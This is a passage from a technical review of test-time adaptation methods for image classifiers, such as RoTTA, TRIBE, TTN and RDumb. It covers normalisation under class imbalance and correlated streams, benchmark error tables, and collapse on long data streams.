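| LAME | 39.5 | 40.5 | 71.4 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 73.8 | 88.0 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 | 69.2 |

RoTTA had the lowest average error on all three datasets, and LAME was the only other method that beat the source model on all three. Later methods have improved on these 2023 scores. In *One Pool Is Not Enough*, for example, Tseng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divided the memory into clusters, which lowered the error of RoTTA and two later methods on every dataset they tried.

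On CIFAR100-C, three methods collapsed during the stream. Tent's error was 53.3% on the first corruption and 93.0% on the third. The error from training on pseudo-labels passed 90% on the fifth corruption, and NOTE's did on the tenth. All three ended above 97%, close to the 99% that random guessing would give. RoTTA's error stayed between 25.4% and 42.9%.

CoTTA failed differently on CIFAR100-C. Its error rose only from 49.2% to 56.2%, and on average it was almost the same as with test-batch statistics and no training. Its safeguards thus prevented a collapse but could not make up for the poor normalisation.

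The way Yuan and colleagues ran NOTE may partly explain its collapse. Gong and colleagues had trained their networks with IABN layers, but the RobustBench networks have ordinary BN layers, so Yuan and colleagues probably added IABN layers after training. On the first corruption, NOTE had a lower error than the source model on CIFAR10-C (18.0% against 34.8%) but a higher one on CIFAR100-C (45.7% against 30.8%). This matches Gong and colleagues' finding that adding IABN layers after training helps on CIFAR10-C and hurts on CIFAR100-C. But the added layers wouldn't explain why NOTE's error then rose to 98.2%.

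RoTTA's error on CIFAR100-C also stayed fairly stable when Yuan and colleagues varied the stream from shuffled to correlated with a concentration of 0.001. They also tried batch sizes from 16 to 512, with the same number of images used for training, and RoTTA had the lowest error at every size. The older methods improved with larger batches, except for LAME, which got slightly worse because its neighbours then came from more classes.

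### Mild corruptions

RoTTA does harm in some cases that the averages don't show. The table compares it with the source model and LAME on the CIFAR10-C corruptions where at least one of those two had a lower error than RoTTA.

| CIFAR10-C corruption | Source error (%) | LAME error (%) | RoTTA error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9.3 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Snow | 25.1 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 26.6 | 18.6 | 30.7 |
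| JPEG compression | 30.3 | 22.6 | 27.8 |

RoTTA made more errors than the unadapted network on brightness and elastic distortion. LAME did better than RoTTA on the same four corruptions where it had beaten NOTE in Gong and colleagues' test. RoTTA adapts the network on these corruptions even though it needs little correction.

The split is sharper on CIFAR100-C. LAME had a lower error than RoTTA on eight of the 15 corruptions: motion blur, defocus blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and impulse noise. The source model misclassified less than 42% of the images in each of these and more than 45% in each of the seven others. On impulse noise, for example, the error was 39.4% for the source model, 32.3% for LAME and 42.9% for RoTTA. RoTTA also had a slightly higher error than the source model on motion blur and defocus blur.

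RoTTA's lower average error on CIFAR100-C therefore comes from severe corruptions, where it makes far fewer errors than LAME. LAME misclassified 74.6% of pixelated images and RoTTA 31.3%. With Gaussian noise, the figures were 72.8% and 38.7%. Because the benchmark uses only the highest severity, such cases are more common in it than they might be for a camera in ordinary weather. For a stream with mostly mild changes, these results favour LAME.

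### Ten orders of corruptions

Yuan and colleagues tested ten sequences of corruptions, because a single sequence might happen to suit one method. RoTTA's error ranged from 25.2% to 27.7% on CIFAR10-C and from 35.0% to 36.3% on CIFAR100-C. On both datasets, its error was lowest with the sequence used for the main results.

The average over all ten orders is a fairer summary. On CIFAR10-C, RoTTA's average error was 26.2%, and the next best method, NOTE, had 30.5%. This lead of 4.3 points is smaller than the 5.9 points in the main results, and it varied from 2.2 to 5.9 points depending on the order. On CIFAR100-C, RoTTA's average error was 35.9% and LAME was next with 40.6%, a lead of 4.7 points compared with 5.5 in the main results.

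The summary table in the main paper contains two mistakes about other methods. It lists the same error rates for pseudo-labels as for test-batch statistics, 75.2% and 52.9%, but the pseudo-label results in *Supplementary Materials for Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* average 83.4% and 90.1%. It also lists 82.3% for Tent on CIFAR10-C, but the supplementary results average 85.3%. RoTTA's own averages are correct, so the top of the ranking doesn't change.

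The separate results also show how error on the same corruption differs early and late in a stream. On CIFAR10-C, NOTE and RoTTA had nearly equal errors on brightness when it came first, 10.1% and 10.4%. When it came last, NOTE's error was 19.0% and RoTTA's was 12.8%. The source model's error is 9.3% in either position. Adapting to 14 other corruptions first therefore nearly doubled NOTE's error on these images but raised RoTTA's by only 2.4 points.

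On CIFAR100-C, RoTTA tends to do worse at the start of a stream. In the two of ten corruption orders that begin with low contrast, its error on that corruption was 41.7% and 41.4%, compared with 31.0% to 36.4% in the other eight. This is consistent with RoTTA's slow teacher, which needs several corruptions to absorb what the student has learned. An operator who restarts the system often would lose part of the benefit of adaptation.

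RoTTA's error on a corruption also depends on which corruption came immediately before it. Its error on low-contrast images from CIFAR10-C was 16.5% when they followed defocus blur and 31.4% when they followed shot noise. Blur and low contrast both reduce the variation within an image, while noise increases it, so the stored variances probably had to change more after the noise. NOTE's error on low contrast ranged from 9.6% to 16.7% across the ten orders and was lower than RoTTA's in every order. Its IABN layers can correct low contrast in each image separately, which helps immediately after the corruption changes.

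### DomainNet: changes of style

DomainNet contains about 0.6 million images in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate 101-layer ResNet on each style and tested it on the other five in alphabetical order, again with images of the same class arriving in runs. The table gives each network's average error (%) over its five test styles.

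| Style used for training | Source model | LAME | RoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 69.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Infographics | 69.1 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Paintings | 68.1 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Quick drawings | 94.8 | 94.7 | 85.3 |
| Photographs | 67.6 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Sketches | 67.5 | 65.2 | 61.8 |

RoTTA beats LAME by 2.2 points on average, mostly because of the network trained on quick drawings. Without that network, the average lead shrinks to 0.7 points, and LAME is slightly better for two of the other five networks. The network trained on quick drawings still misclassifies 85.3% of the images after adaptation, so its large improvement has little practical value.

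RoTTA gains less here than on the corruption benchmarks. The small memory and the kind of shift may both contribute. New statistics can compensate for a change in brightness or contrast, but a sketch of a bird lacks the colours and textures that a network trained on photographs relies on.

### Removing one part at a time

Yuan and colleagues replaced each part of RoTTA with a more common alternative. The first variant uses test-batch statistics in the BN layers. The second adapts the network directly to the incoming batches, without a memory. The third minimises entropy on the memory instead of using what they call robust training.

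| Version | CIFAR10-C error (%) | CIFAR100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without RBN | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| Without CSTU | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| Without robust training | 78.2 | 95.0 |
| Full RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |

Without RBN, the errors are close to the 75.2% and 52.9% obtained with test-batch statistics alone. A balanced memory and a careful loss therefore can't make up for wrong normalisation at test time.

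Without the memory, RoTTA does worse than the source model on CIFAR10-C and about as well as it on CIFAR100-C. The full method also takes its normalisation statistics from the memory, so removing the memory probably changes both the normalisation and the training signal. The stored variances may then shrink, as in the earlier example with alternating batches.

The result without robust training shows that entropy minimisation can fail on a long stream even with good normalisation and a balanced memory. On CIFAR100-C, this variant's error is higher than Tent's 92.8%. This may help explain why NOTE, which also minimises entropy on a balanced memory, collapsed on the same dataset.

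But this variant removes the teacher, the altered copies and the age weights together, so the 60-point difference on CIFAR100-C can't show what time-aware reweighting contributes. A direct test would keep the teacher and the altered copies but give every stored image the same weight. Yuan and colleagues report no such test in the paper or the supplement. Their experiment with λₜ changes how much age affects which images leave the memory, but not the weights in the loss.

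The tests of teacher speed provide some indirect evidence. With a step of 5%, the teacher has a half-life of 13.5 updates and follows the student closely, yet the error is 44.8%, not 95.0%. Most of the protection against collapse must therefore come from something other than a slow teacher. The most likely source is the loss, which trains for agreement between two views of an image and not just for higher confidence, but the age weights could also contribute. These weights might also slightly reduce accuracy by giving the classes in the current run most of the influence on training.

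### Tuning and the risk of collapse

Yuan and colleagues used the same settings on all three datasets, which is a point in RoTTA's favour. However, the default values of α, the teacher's step and the two eviction weights were also the best of those they tried on the CIFAR100-C stream used for the main results. If they chose the defaults from these results, the 35.0% error is slightly lower than an operator should expect, because an operator has no labels for making the same choice. The nearest alternatives mostly raise the error by one to three points, so this would not explain RoTTA's lead over the source model.

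RoTTA never collapsed in these experiments, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to recover if it does. Their longest corruption streams contain 150,000 images, equivalent to about four hours of video at ten frames a second. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* later included RoTTA among the methods that lose accuracy on much longer streams, because a teacher updated slowly from its student eventually reproduces the student's errors.

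## From 2023: normalisation when some classes are missing or rare

A slow running average, such as the one in RoTTA, evens out batches that each hold one class, provided the other classes turn up later. It can't correct for a class that stays common throughout the stream, as cars do on a long motorway drive. In the earlier two-class example, the channel's mean is 2.4 instead of 0 when 90% of the stream is class A, and a slower average doesn't change that.

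A class-balanced memory helps only if the stream has recently included images of the rare classes. Su, Xu and Jia (2023), in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this by removing more images from some classes of CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C than from others before arranging them in runs. At an imbalance factor (the ratio of the most common class to the least common) of 100, each corruption in CIFAR10-C keeps 1,000 images of the most common class and 10 of the rarest. RoTTA's error rose from 25.2% to 30.5% on CIFAR10-C and from 35.0% to 45.7% on CIFAR100-C, where the source model's error was 47.5%.

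Imbalance may not explain the whole rise. Thinning also cuts CIFAR10-C to about 2,480 images per corruption, or 39 batches instead of 156, so a slow method has less time to adapt.

### Balanced BN: separate statistics for each class

Su and colleagues' method, TRIBE, replaces each BN layer with a balanced BN layer, which stores a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ² for every class k in every channel. The network's own predictions decide which class each image counts towards. If m is an image's average value in the channel, the layer updates the mean as follows:

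δₖ = η · Σ (m − μₖ), summed over the images labelled k

new μₖ = μₖ + δₖ

new σₖ² = σₖ² − δₖ² + η · Σ (v − σₖ²), summed over the same images

Here v is the image's average squared distance from the old μₖ, and η sets the speed. With the value for CIFAR10-C, 0.005, a batch of 64 images of one class moves that class's mean 32% of the way to the batch mean. The other classes keep their old values. The layer then combines the K classes with equal weight, however often each occurs:

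μ = (1/K) · Σ μₖ

σ² = (1/K) · Σ (σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)

Suppose the layer has stored means of 3 and −3 for classes A and B, with a variance of 1 for each, and only A's images arrive. They match A's stored mean, and B's stored values don't change, so the overall mean stays at 0 and the overall variance at 1 + 9 = 10. A's mean is therefore normalised to +0.95, just as in a balanced batch. Test-batch statistics would have normalised it to 0.

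This example assumes that the layer already has both class means. A trained network stores only one mean and one variance per channel, so every class has to start from those shared values, here 0 and 10. A first long run of A brings A's statistics to 3 and 1 and leaves B's at 0 and 10. The overall mean becomes 1.5 and the variance 7.75, which puts A at +0.54, a weaker signal but still a usable one. With ten classes, the first run would move the overall mean by only a tenth of the gap between the starting mean and A's mean.

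Separate statistics have a drawback when conditions change. If fog lowers every value by 7 during a run of A, A's mean falls from 3 to −4, but B's stays at −3 because no image of B has arrived. The overall mean is then −3.5, and A lands at −0.45, on B's side. Su and colleagues therefore blend the class-wise update with a class-blind one:

new μₖ = μₖ + (1 − γ) · δₖ + γ · (1/K) · Σ δⱼ, summed over all classes j

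Here γ is a blending parameter, not the BN layer's scale. The variances follow the same pattern. With γ = 0.5 and two classes, B's mean moves a third as far as A's, even though only samples from A arrive. In the fog example, B's mean ends at −5.3 and the overall mean at −4.7, so A is positive again after normalisation. With γ = 1, all class means move by the same amount, and the layer behaves like RoTTA's robust BN.

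Su and colleagues set γ to 0 for CIFAR10-C, 0.1 for CIFAR100-C and 0.5 for ImageNet-C, where the predictions are least reliable. At an imbalance factor of 100, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased TRIBE's error on CIFAR10-C from 19.5% to 43.3%. On CIFAR100-C, all the values they tried gave errors between 32.3% and 33.3%, so class-wise statistics matter much less to TRIBE on that dataset's hundred classes than on CIFAR10-C's ten.

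### Three networks and an anchor

TRIBE also trains the affine parameters, using a teacher, a student and an anchor. Its teacher isn't a slow average of the student, as in CoTTA and RoTTA. The two share most of their weights but update their BN layers separately. The anchor is a frozen copy of the source model with balanced BN layers, so its statistics follow the stream but its weights never change. For each batch, TRIBE works as follows:

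1. The teacher predicts the images, and TRIBE keeps those whose entropy is below a threshold for training.
2. The student predicts strongly altered copies of these images and learns to match the teacher's pseudo-labels.
3. A second loss measures the squared difference between the teacher's and the anchor's probabilities for the same images.
4. One optimiser step changes the affine parameters to lower the first loss plus half of the second.

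The threshold is strict on CIFAR10-C. If all the remaining probability goes to one rival class, the leading class needs about 97.6%.

TRIBE has no memory bank. On the ordinary PTTA stream from CIFAR10-C, balanced BN without training had an error of 24.7%, slightly below the 25.2% of the full RoTTA method, and training reduced the error to 16.1%. Robust BN applied directly to the incoming batches had an error of 46.3%, or 29.5% with an update rate ten times lower. At an imbalance factor of 200, however, the slower rate didn't help, and robust BN had an error of 46.7%, compared with 30.2% for balanced BN and 41.7% for the source model.

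### TRIBE and RoTTA under imbalance

The table gives error rates (%) on the PTTA stream, both balanced and with an imbalance factor of 100. "All images" is the ordinary error rate, which common classes dominate. "Class average" is the mean of the per-class error rates, which weights every class equally.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, balanced | CIFAR10-C, imbalanced: all images | CIFAR10-C, imbalanced: class average | CIFAR100-C, balanced | CIFAR100-C, imbalanced: all images | CIFAR100-C, imbalanced: class average |
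|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Test-batch statistics | 75.2 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 42.6 | 30.8 | 73.8 | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 42.0 |
| TRIBE | 16.1 | 19.5 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.0 |

TRIBE leads on every measure, but its lead over RoTTA on CIFAR10-C is 11.0 points over all images and only 4.4 points by class average, so Balanced BN mainly protects the common classes. Those classes must do worse than the rare ones under ordinary test-batch statistics, since Su and colleagues report an error of 70.0% over all images but 50.7% by class average. The single-channel example shows the same pattern. When A fills 90% of the stream, A lands near zero and B lands at −2.62, well on its own side. These results conflict with Su and colleagues' explanation that ordinary statistics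 fail because a mean biased towards the common classes leads the network to misclassify the rare ones.

On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error was 62.3% and RoTTA's 66.9%. When Su and colleagues ran through the imbalanced CIFAR10-C stream five times, raising the severity from 1 to 5, TRIBE's average error was 10.5%, compared with 20.2% for RoTTA and 22.9% for the source model.

Stronger correlation lowered TRIBE's error on CIFAR10-C from 19.9% on a nearly shuffled stream to 12.4% at a Dirichlet concentration of 0.001, while RoTTA's error rose from 20.5% to 29.1%. TRIBE's training may bias the network towards predicting the class of the current run, which helps while the run lasts. On CIFAR100-C, where runs are shorter and predictions less certain, TRIBE's error rose from 32.7% to 36.0%.

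TRIBE takes 4.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.3 for RoTTA. With many classes, storage is a bigger problem than speed. A ResNet-50 has about 26,500 BN channels, so 1,000 classes require about 53 million stored means and variances, twice the number of weights in the network.

*pFedBBN* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer in networks on separate devices, each of which adapts to its own data. Each device then receives an average of all the devices' models, weighted towards those with balanced statistics similar to its own. Ordinary BN statistics would suit this weighting less well, because two devices in the same fog could have different statistics merely because one had photographed more cars.

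### Mixing training and test statistics in each channel

Schneider and colleagues mixed training and test statistics in the same proportion throughout the network. In TTN (test-time normalisation), each channel has its own proportion. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, use the formulas

mean = w · test mean + (1 − w) · training mean

variance = w · test variance + (1 − w) · training variance + w · (1 − w) · (test mean − training mean)²

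They learn w before deployment, using labelled training images. They make an altered copy of each image to imitate a change in conditions, then compare how the training loss would change each channel's affine parameters for the original and the copy. Channels with the largest differences start with the highest w. They then refine w by training further on altered images, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

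For a batch containing only class A, the example channel would put A at +0.86 with w = 0.1 and at +0.54 with w = 0.5, so TTN preserves more class information when w is small. But w is larger for channels that react strongly to changed conditions, so a channel that reacts to both fog and cars can lose information about cars.

TTN works well on small batches. On CIFAR10-C, where the source model's error was 18.3%, Lim and colleagues measured an error of 11.8% with TTN and 15.0% with test-batch statistics at a batch size of 64. At a batch size of 2, the errors were 15.8% and 35.7%. But learning the proportions added little. Averaged over six batch sizes, TTN's error was 13.9%, compared with 14.0% for Schneider and colleagues' mixture. On CIFAR100-C, TTN did worse than the mixture on average (42.3% against 40.0%) because its error reached 57.7% on single images, above the source model's 46.8%.

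Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, instead look for channels that carry class information and leave their statistics alone. Before deployment, they feed the network training images of one class at a time and score each channel by how far its statistics move:

score = (class mean − overall mean)² + (class standard deviation − overall standard deviation)²

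The example channel scores 13.7 for class A, while a channel that behaves similarly for every class scores close to zero. At test time, the highest-scoring channels keep their training statistics and the others use those of the test batch. The share of channels that adapt falls steadily from all of them in the first BN layer to none in the last.

The decline comes from an experiment in which Vianna and colleagues adapted a network only up to a chosen layer. When a batch held few classes, adapting the later layers caused most of the harm. They suggest that the classes lie far apart in those layers, so subtracting one class's mean moves its images a long way towards the decision boundary. The harm to images of other classes is small. A network adapted to a batch of one class then did worst on that class, which also supports the interpretation of the imbalance results above.

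Hybrid-TTN makes two passes. The first treats all classes as equally likely, and the second weights the scores by how often the first predicted each class. The table gives the errors (%) on CIFAR-10 for batches of 500 images from a single class.

| Version | Undamaged images | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 5.0 | 40.8 |
| Test-batch statistics | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Decline with depth, channels chosen at random | 26.9 | 54.0 |
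| Class scores, all classes weighted equally | 19.1 | 42.1 |
| Hybrid-TTN | 13.0 | 37.0 |
| Hybrid-TTN, given the true class frequencies | 12.8 | 32.7 |

Most of the protection comes from adapting fewer channels in later layers, even when those channels are chosen at random. Hybrid-TTN beats the source model only at severity 5, and by much less than the spread of about 22 points across its test cases. Vianna and colleagues fairly present it as a way to avoid disasters. Across all their CIFAR-10 tests, Hybrid-TTN had a median rank of 1.0, compared with 2.0 for the source model. They also tested it on liver ultrasound images from a hospital that hadn't supplied training data. It beat the source model when all the patients had healthy livers, but when all had fatty livers, it did so only when the researchers added heavy noise.

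These tests use separate batches, not a stream, so they don't show how Hybrid-TTN performs under drift. Like TTN, it needs labelled training data before deployment.

### Averaging over past batches to restore class diversity

Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that small batches do harm mainly because they contain too few classes. Their method, TEMA (test-time exponential moving average), normalises with an EMA of the means and variances of successive test batches. They choose the EMA's step so that the images it covers contain about as many classes as a training batch. TEMA requires no training data.

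By their count, an EMA with a step of 0.1 covers 21 batches, and one with a step of 0.01 covers 229. With batches of four images, a step of 0.1 therefore covers 84 images. The rule balances class diversity against a penalty for using batches from too far back. For ten classes and test batches of four, it selects 0.1 if the training batches had 128 images.

Their formula for the expected number of classes, which simplifies to K · N / (N + K − 1) for N images and K classes, wrongly treats every possible set of class totals as equally likely, although the images are supposed to be independent draws. For ten classes, it gives 1.82 in a batch of 2 and 9.34 in a batch of 128, whereas independent draws give 1.90 and almost exactly 10. The rule only chooses among four steps, so the mistake may do little harm in practice.

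The full method also mixes in the training statistics, more strongly in layers where the two sets of statistics differ most. On a shuffled stream of changing corruptions from CIFAR10-C, its error was 20.2% with batches of 200 and 21.1% with single images, while the error with test-batch statistics rose from 20.4% to 89.8%. When corruption severity rose and fell gradually, the full method's error stayed between 13.5% and 14.4% at all six batch sizes, compared with 24.7% for the source model.

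None of this applies to long runs of one class. The rule calculates diversity from the batch size, regardless of which classes arrive, so the 84 images could all be cars. The EMA of the variances also leaves out the distance between batch means, a problem RoTTA avoids by taking its statistics from a mixed memory. Su, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent samples.

### Networks without batch normalisation

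Group normalisation computes a mean and a variance within one image, over a group of channels. Layer normalisation, which is common in vision transformers, computes them over all the channels. Neither uses the rest of the batch, so a long run of car images can't change how the network normalises the next image.

For example, a group might consist of two channels with values (3, −3) for class A and (−3, 3) for class B. For either class, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3, so A becomes (+1, −1) and B becomes (−1, +1). If fog lowers both channels by 5, A's values become (−2, −8), with a mean of −5 and the same standard deviation, so they still normalise to (+1, −1). Normalisation can remove this fog using a single image, and it preserves the class information because that lies in the difference between the channels. But if the fog lowers only the first channel, by 7, A's values become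 (−4, −3), which normalise to (−1, +1), the pattern for B. Correcting that would require statistics for each channel from other foggy images.

SAR (Niu and colleagues, 2023) combines such networks with a more cautious form of Tent. It skips images whose predictions have high entropy, because these tend to produce large and unreliable gradients, and it favours weights where small changes barely affect the loss. DELTA (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023) keeps BN but uses batch renormalisation, which combines the current batch's statistics with moving averages over earlier test batches. It also tracks how often the network predicts each class and gives images of rare classes more weight in the entropy loss.

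Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) compared these methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5 in *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*. They added their own combination of class reweighting, selection by entropy and a temperature of 1.2, which makes predictions less confident. On the BN network they also used batch renormalisation. The table gives the errors (%) at three batch sizes.

| Network | Method | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
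|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Tent | 60.6 | 79.2 | 99.9 |
| | SAR | 59.0 | 81.1 | 99.9 |
| | DELTA | 53.7 | 60.8 | 79.8 |
| | Combination | 53.1 | 59.6 | 79.7 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Tent | 75.9 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| | SAR | 60.7 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| | DELTA | 54.8 | 56.5 | 76.1 |
| | Combination | 53.5 | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | Tent | 49.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
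| | SAR | 43.1 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| | DELTA | 41.1 | 41.4 | 49.1 |
| | Combination | 40.2 | 40.4 | 45.3 |

Without BN, batch size hardly affects Tent, but its error on the group-normalised network is still about 76%. Class reweighting and the temperature lowered the error to 53.7% at a batch size of 16, so the entropy loss must have caused much of it. Tent's error was also high with a vision transformer, at 94.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, compared with 74.6% for SAR and 61.3% for DELTA.

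On a BN network with very small batches, SAR fails as completely as Tent, despite its selection of images. DELTA's reweighting fails on single images because it divides each image's weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, which is always 1 when the batch is one image. Mounsaveng and colleagues fixed this by storing the weights of a few earlier images. Storing two lowered the error on the group-normalised network from 76.1% to 61.1%, but storing 16 lowered it only to 65.9%.

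The same division weakens DELTA on correlated streams. If the network labels every image in a batch "car", all the weights are equal, and the division leaves each image with the same influence it has in Tent. Mounsaveng and colleagues tested class order with a design from the SAR paper, which shows 100 images at each of 1,000 steps and favours a different class each time. At the most extreme setting, about 99.8% of the images in a step belong to one class. The BN network got worse with every method as the imbalance grew. On the group-normalised network, reweighting worked best with mild imbalance and larger batches, but its accuracy dropped sharply at the extremes, where SAR was steadier. The transformer did best overall and was stable with batches of 8 or 16, but lost accuracy with smaller ones.

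Using a network without BN therefore solves only part of the problem, because the training loss still needs protection. Whoever trains the network also has to make that choice, since an operator can't simply replace the normalisation layers of a trained network.

### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

Balanced BN, DELTA's reweighting and the second pass of Hybrid-TTN all depend on predicted classes, which are least reliable under severe corruption. Balanced BN is especially vulnerable to wrong predictions because it counts every image towards a class, including uncertain ones that TRIBE leaves out of the training loss.

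Suppose a long run of class A arrives and the network mislabels 13 of every 64 images as B. Only images of A then update B's stored mean, so it moves from −3 towards 3. At the update speed used for CIFAR10-C, it covers half the distance in about ten batches. The overall mean also moves, from 0 towards 3, which pushes A's normalised values towards zero and produces more wrong labels. If this continues, the layer eventually normalises A as it would have from the start with test-batch statistics.

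Vianna and colleagues' results indicate how much wrong predictions increase their method's error. Knowing the true class frequencies would have lowered the error by only 0.2 points on undamaged images, but by 4.3 points at severity 5. Even at severity 5, using predicted frequencies was better than treating all classes as equally likely.

The consequences can be much worse in TRIBE. Without the anchor loss, its error on the balanced PTTA stream from CIFAR10-C was 88.4% instead of 16.1%. Su and colleagues suspect that errors build up in the pseudo-labels and then spoil the balanced statistics, but they didn't test this directly. Their result with robust BN, whose statistics don't depend on the pseudo-labels, supports the suspicion, because the error was only 46.0% when that network trained on its own pseudo-labels without an anchor. When neither network was trained, balanced BN was far better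 than robust BN.

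## From 2023: long streams, collapse and the speed of recovery

Since 2023, researchers have tested adaptation on streams of several million images, and many methods that looked stable in short tests ended with more errors than the source model. Without its anchor loss, TRIBE collapses during even a single pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR10-C, which is equivalent to about four hours of video.

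### Four schedules for simulated drift

The corruption benchmarks contain no natural changes of weather, so researchers have to choose a schedule for them.

| Schedule | How conditions change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Each corruption stays at full severity until the next replaces it | PTTA |
| Rising and falling | Each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and returns to 1 before the next begins | The gradual test of CoTTA |
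| Recurring | The same sequence of corruptions repeats many times | The main tests of PeTTA |
| Unpredictable | Corruptions follow in random order and blend into one another | Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) |

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built the CCC benchmark from ImageNet photographs. They apply two corruptions to each image and change the severities in steps of 0.25, so fog can fade while noise grows. At each step they choose the change that keeps an unadapted ResNet-50 closest to a fixed accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2%. One run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the ImageNet-C sequence, where corruptions change abruptly.

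Because the difficulty stays constant, a steady rise in error must come from the method and not from harder images. But this also means CCC has no mild conditions, so it can't be used to test whether adaptation does harm in them. Press and colleagues also don't group the images by class, so CCC tests drift without correlation.

Hoang, Vo and Do designed the recurring schedule for *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, giving the example of a surveillance camera that records under similar light every day. They keep the class runs of PTTA and go through the corruptions 20 times. On CIFAR10-C this takes 3 million images, or about 83 hours at ten frames a second. The source model has the same error on every pass, so if an adapted network does worse on the 20th pass than on the first, the adaptation has damaged it.

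### The same methods on abrupt and gradual schedules

Press and colleagues ran the same methods on abrupt ImageNet-C and on CCC. The table gives errors (%) for a ResNet-50. The CCC results are for the version with a target accuracy of 17%, chosen because it is about as difficult as the abrupt sequence. ETA is a form of Tent that trains only on selected images. EATA adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their source values.

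| Method | Abrupt ImageNet-C | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Test-batch statistics | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| Tent | 84.4 | 98.6 |
| CoTTA | 66.0 | 92.3 |
| ETA | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| EATA | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| RDumb | 53.5 | 61.1 |

ETA looked like one of the best methods on the abrupt sequence but failed completely on CCC, where its error is 42.7 points higher and CoTTA's is 26.3 points higher. These increases fit damage that builds up over ten times as many updates, and gradual change is probably not the main reason for them. Test-batch statistics carry nothing from one batch to the next, so the length of CCC can't affect them. Their error is still 3.6 points higher there, so blended corruptions must be somewhat harder to normalise. The error of RDumb, which regularly returns to the source weights, rises by only 7.6 points.

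In Hoang and colleagues' tests, PeTTA had an average error of 60.5% and RoTTA 87.9% on recurring ImageNet-C, where changes are abrupt. On CCC, where changes are gradual, the errors were 64% and 95%. These results don't isolate the effect of gradual change, because only the recurring stream has class runs and CCC is again longer. The gradual test of CoTTA doesn't isolate it either, since it used milder images and more updates than the abrupt test. A clean experiment would keep the images, their severities and the number of updates the same and change only the order of the images.

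### How small errors build up

Press and colleagues call any fall below the source model's accuracy "collapse", while Hoang and colleagues use the word only for a network that stops predicting some classes that still occur. Hoang and colleagues study this second kind of collapse in a model with a single feature, which has a mean of 0 in class A and 2 in class B, and a variance of 1 within each class. The classifier stores a mean and a variance for each class. After labelling a new batch, it moves each class's stored values 5% of the way towards the mean and variance of the samples it has just assigned to that class.

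Suppose 10% of the samples labelled A are actually typical samples of B. The samples labelled A then average 0.2, so A's stored mean drifts from 0 to 0.2. The boundary halfway between the two means moves from 1 to 1.1, which raises the share of B on the wrong side from 16% to 18%. The samples labelled A in the next batches therefore include more samples of B, and A's mean moves further.

Let D be the distance between the true means, d the distance from A's stored mean to B's true mean, and ε the share of samples labelled A that belong to B. A's stored mean keeps approaching B as long as

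ε > 1 − d / D

Once A's mean has covered 10% of the distance, an ε above 10% is enough to push it further. (Hoang and colleagues call ε the false negative rate, although that term usually means the share of B labelled A.) If the condition holds for long enough, A's distribution spreads over all the data, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and the classifier never predicts B again.

In a simulation with 6,000 samples, the two classes merged when Hoang and colleagues changed 10% of the correct B labels to A at every step. Without these changes, the classifier stayed accurate, so some overlap between classes doesn't cause collapse by itself. The model keeps class frequencies fixed, so it can represent a run of one class only as a higher rate of wrong labels.

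The theory predicts that similar classes merge first, because D is small for them. RoTTA followed this pattern on recurring CIFAR10-C. After 20 visits it labelled almost every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane".

Tracking the size of the adapted weights gives little warning of collapse. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation made these weights grow throughout the stream, but the growth became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed.

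### RDumb: returning to the source weights

The simplest protection is to restart. RDumb trains with the loss from ETA and restores the source weights after a fixed number of batches:

1. The network predicts a batch of 64 images, using the batch's own BN statistics.
2. RDumb discards images with an entropy above 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes.
3. It also discards images whose predictions resemble the average of all earlier predictions.
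4. One optimiser step on the affine parameters lowers the entropy of the remaining images, and confident predictions count more.
5. After 1,000 steps, all weights return to their source values.

Step 3 should help on correlated streams. During a run of cars, the average prediction soon leans towards "car", and RDumb then skips further cars in training. This doesn't protect the BN statistics, which still come from the batch of cars.

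A thousand steps cover 64,000 images, or about 1 hour and 47 minutes at ten frames a second. Press and colleagues chose this interval using four kinds of corruption that don't appear in the main tests:

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 57.9 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

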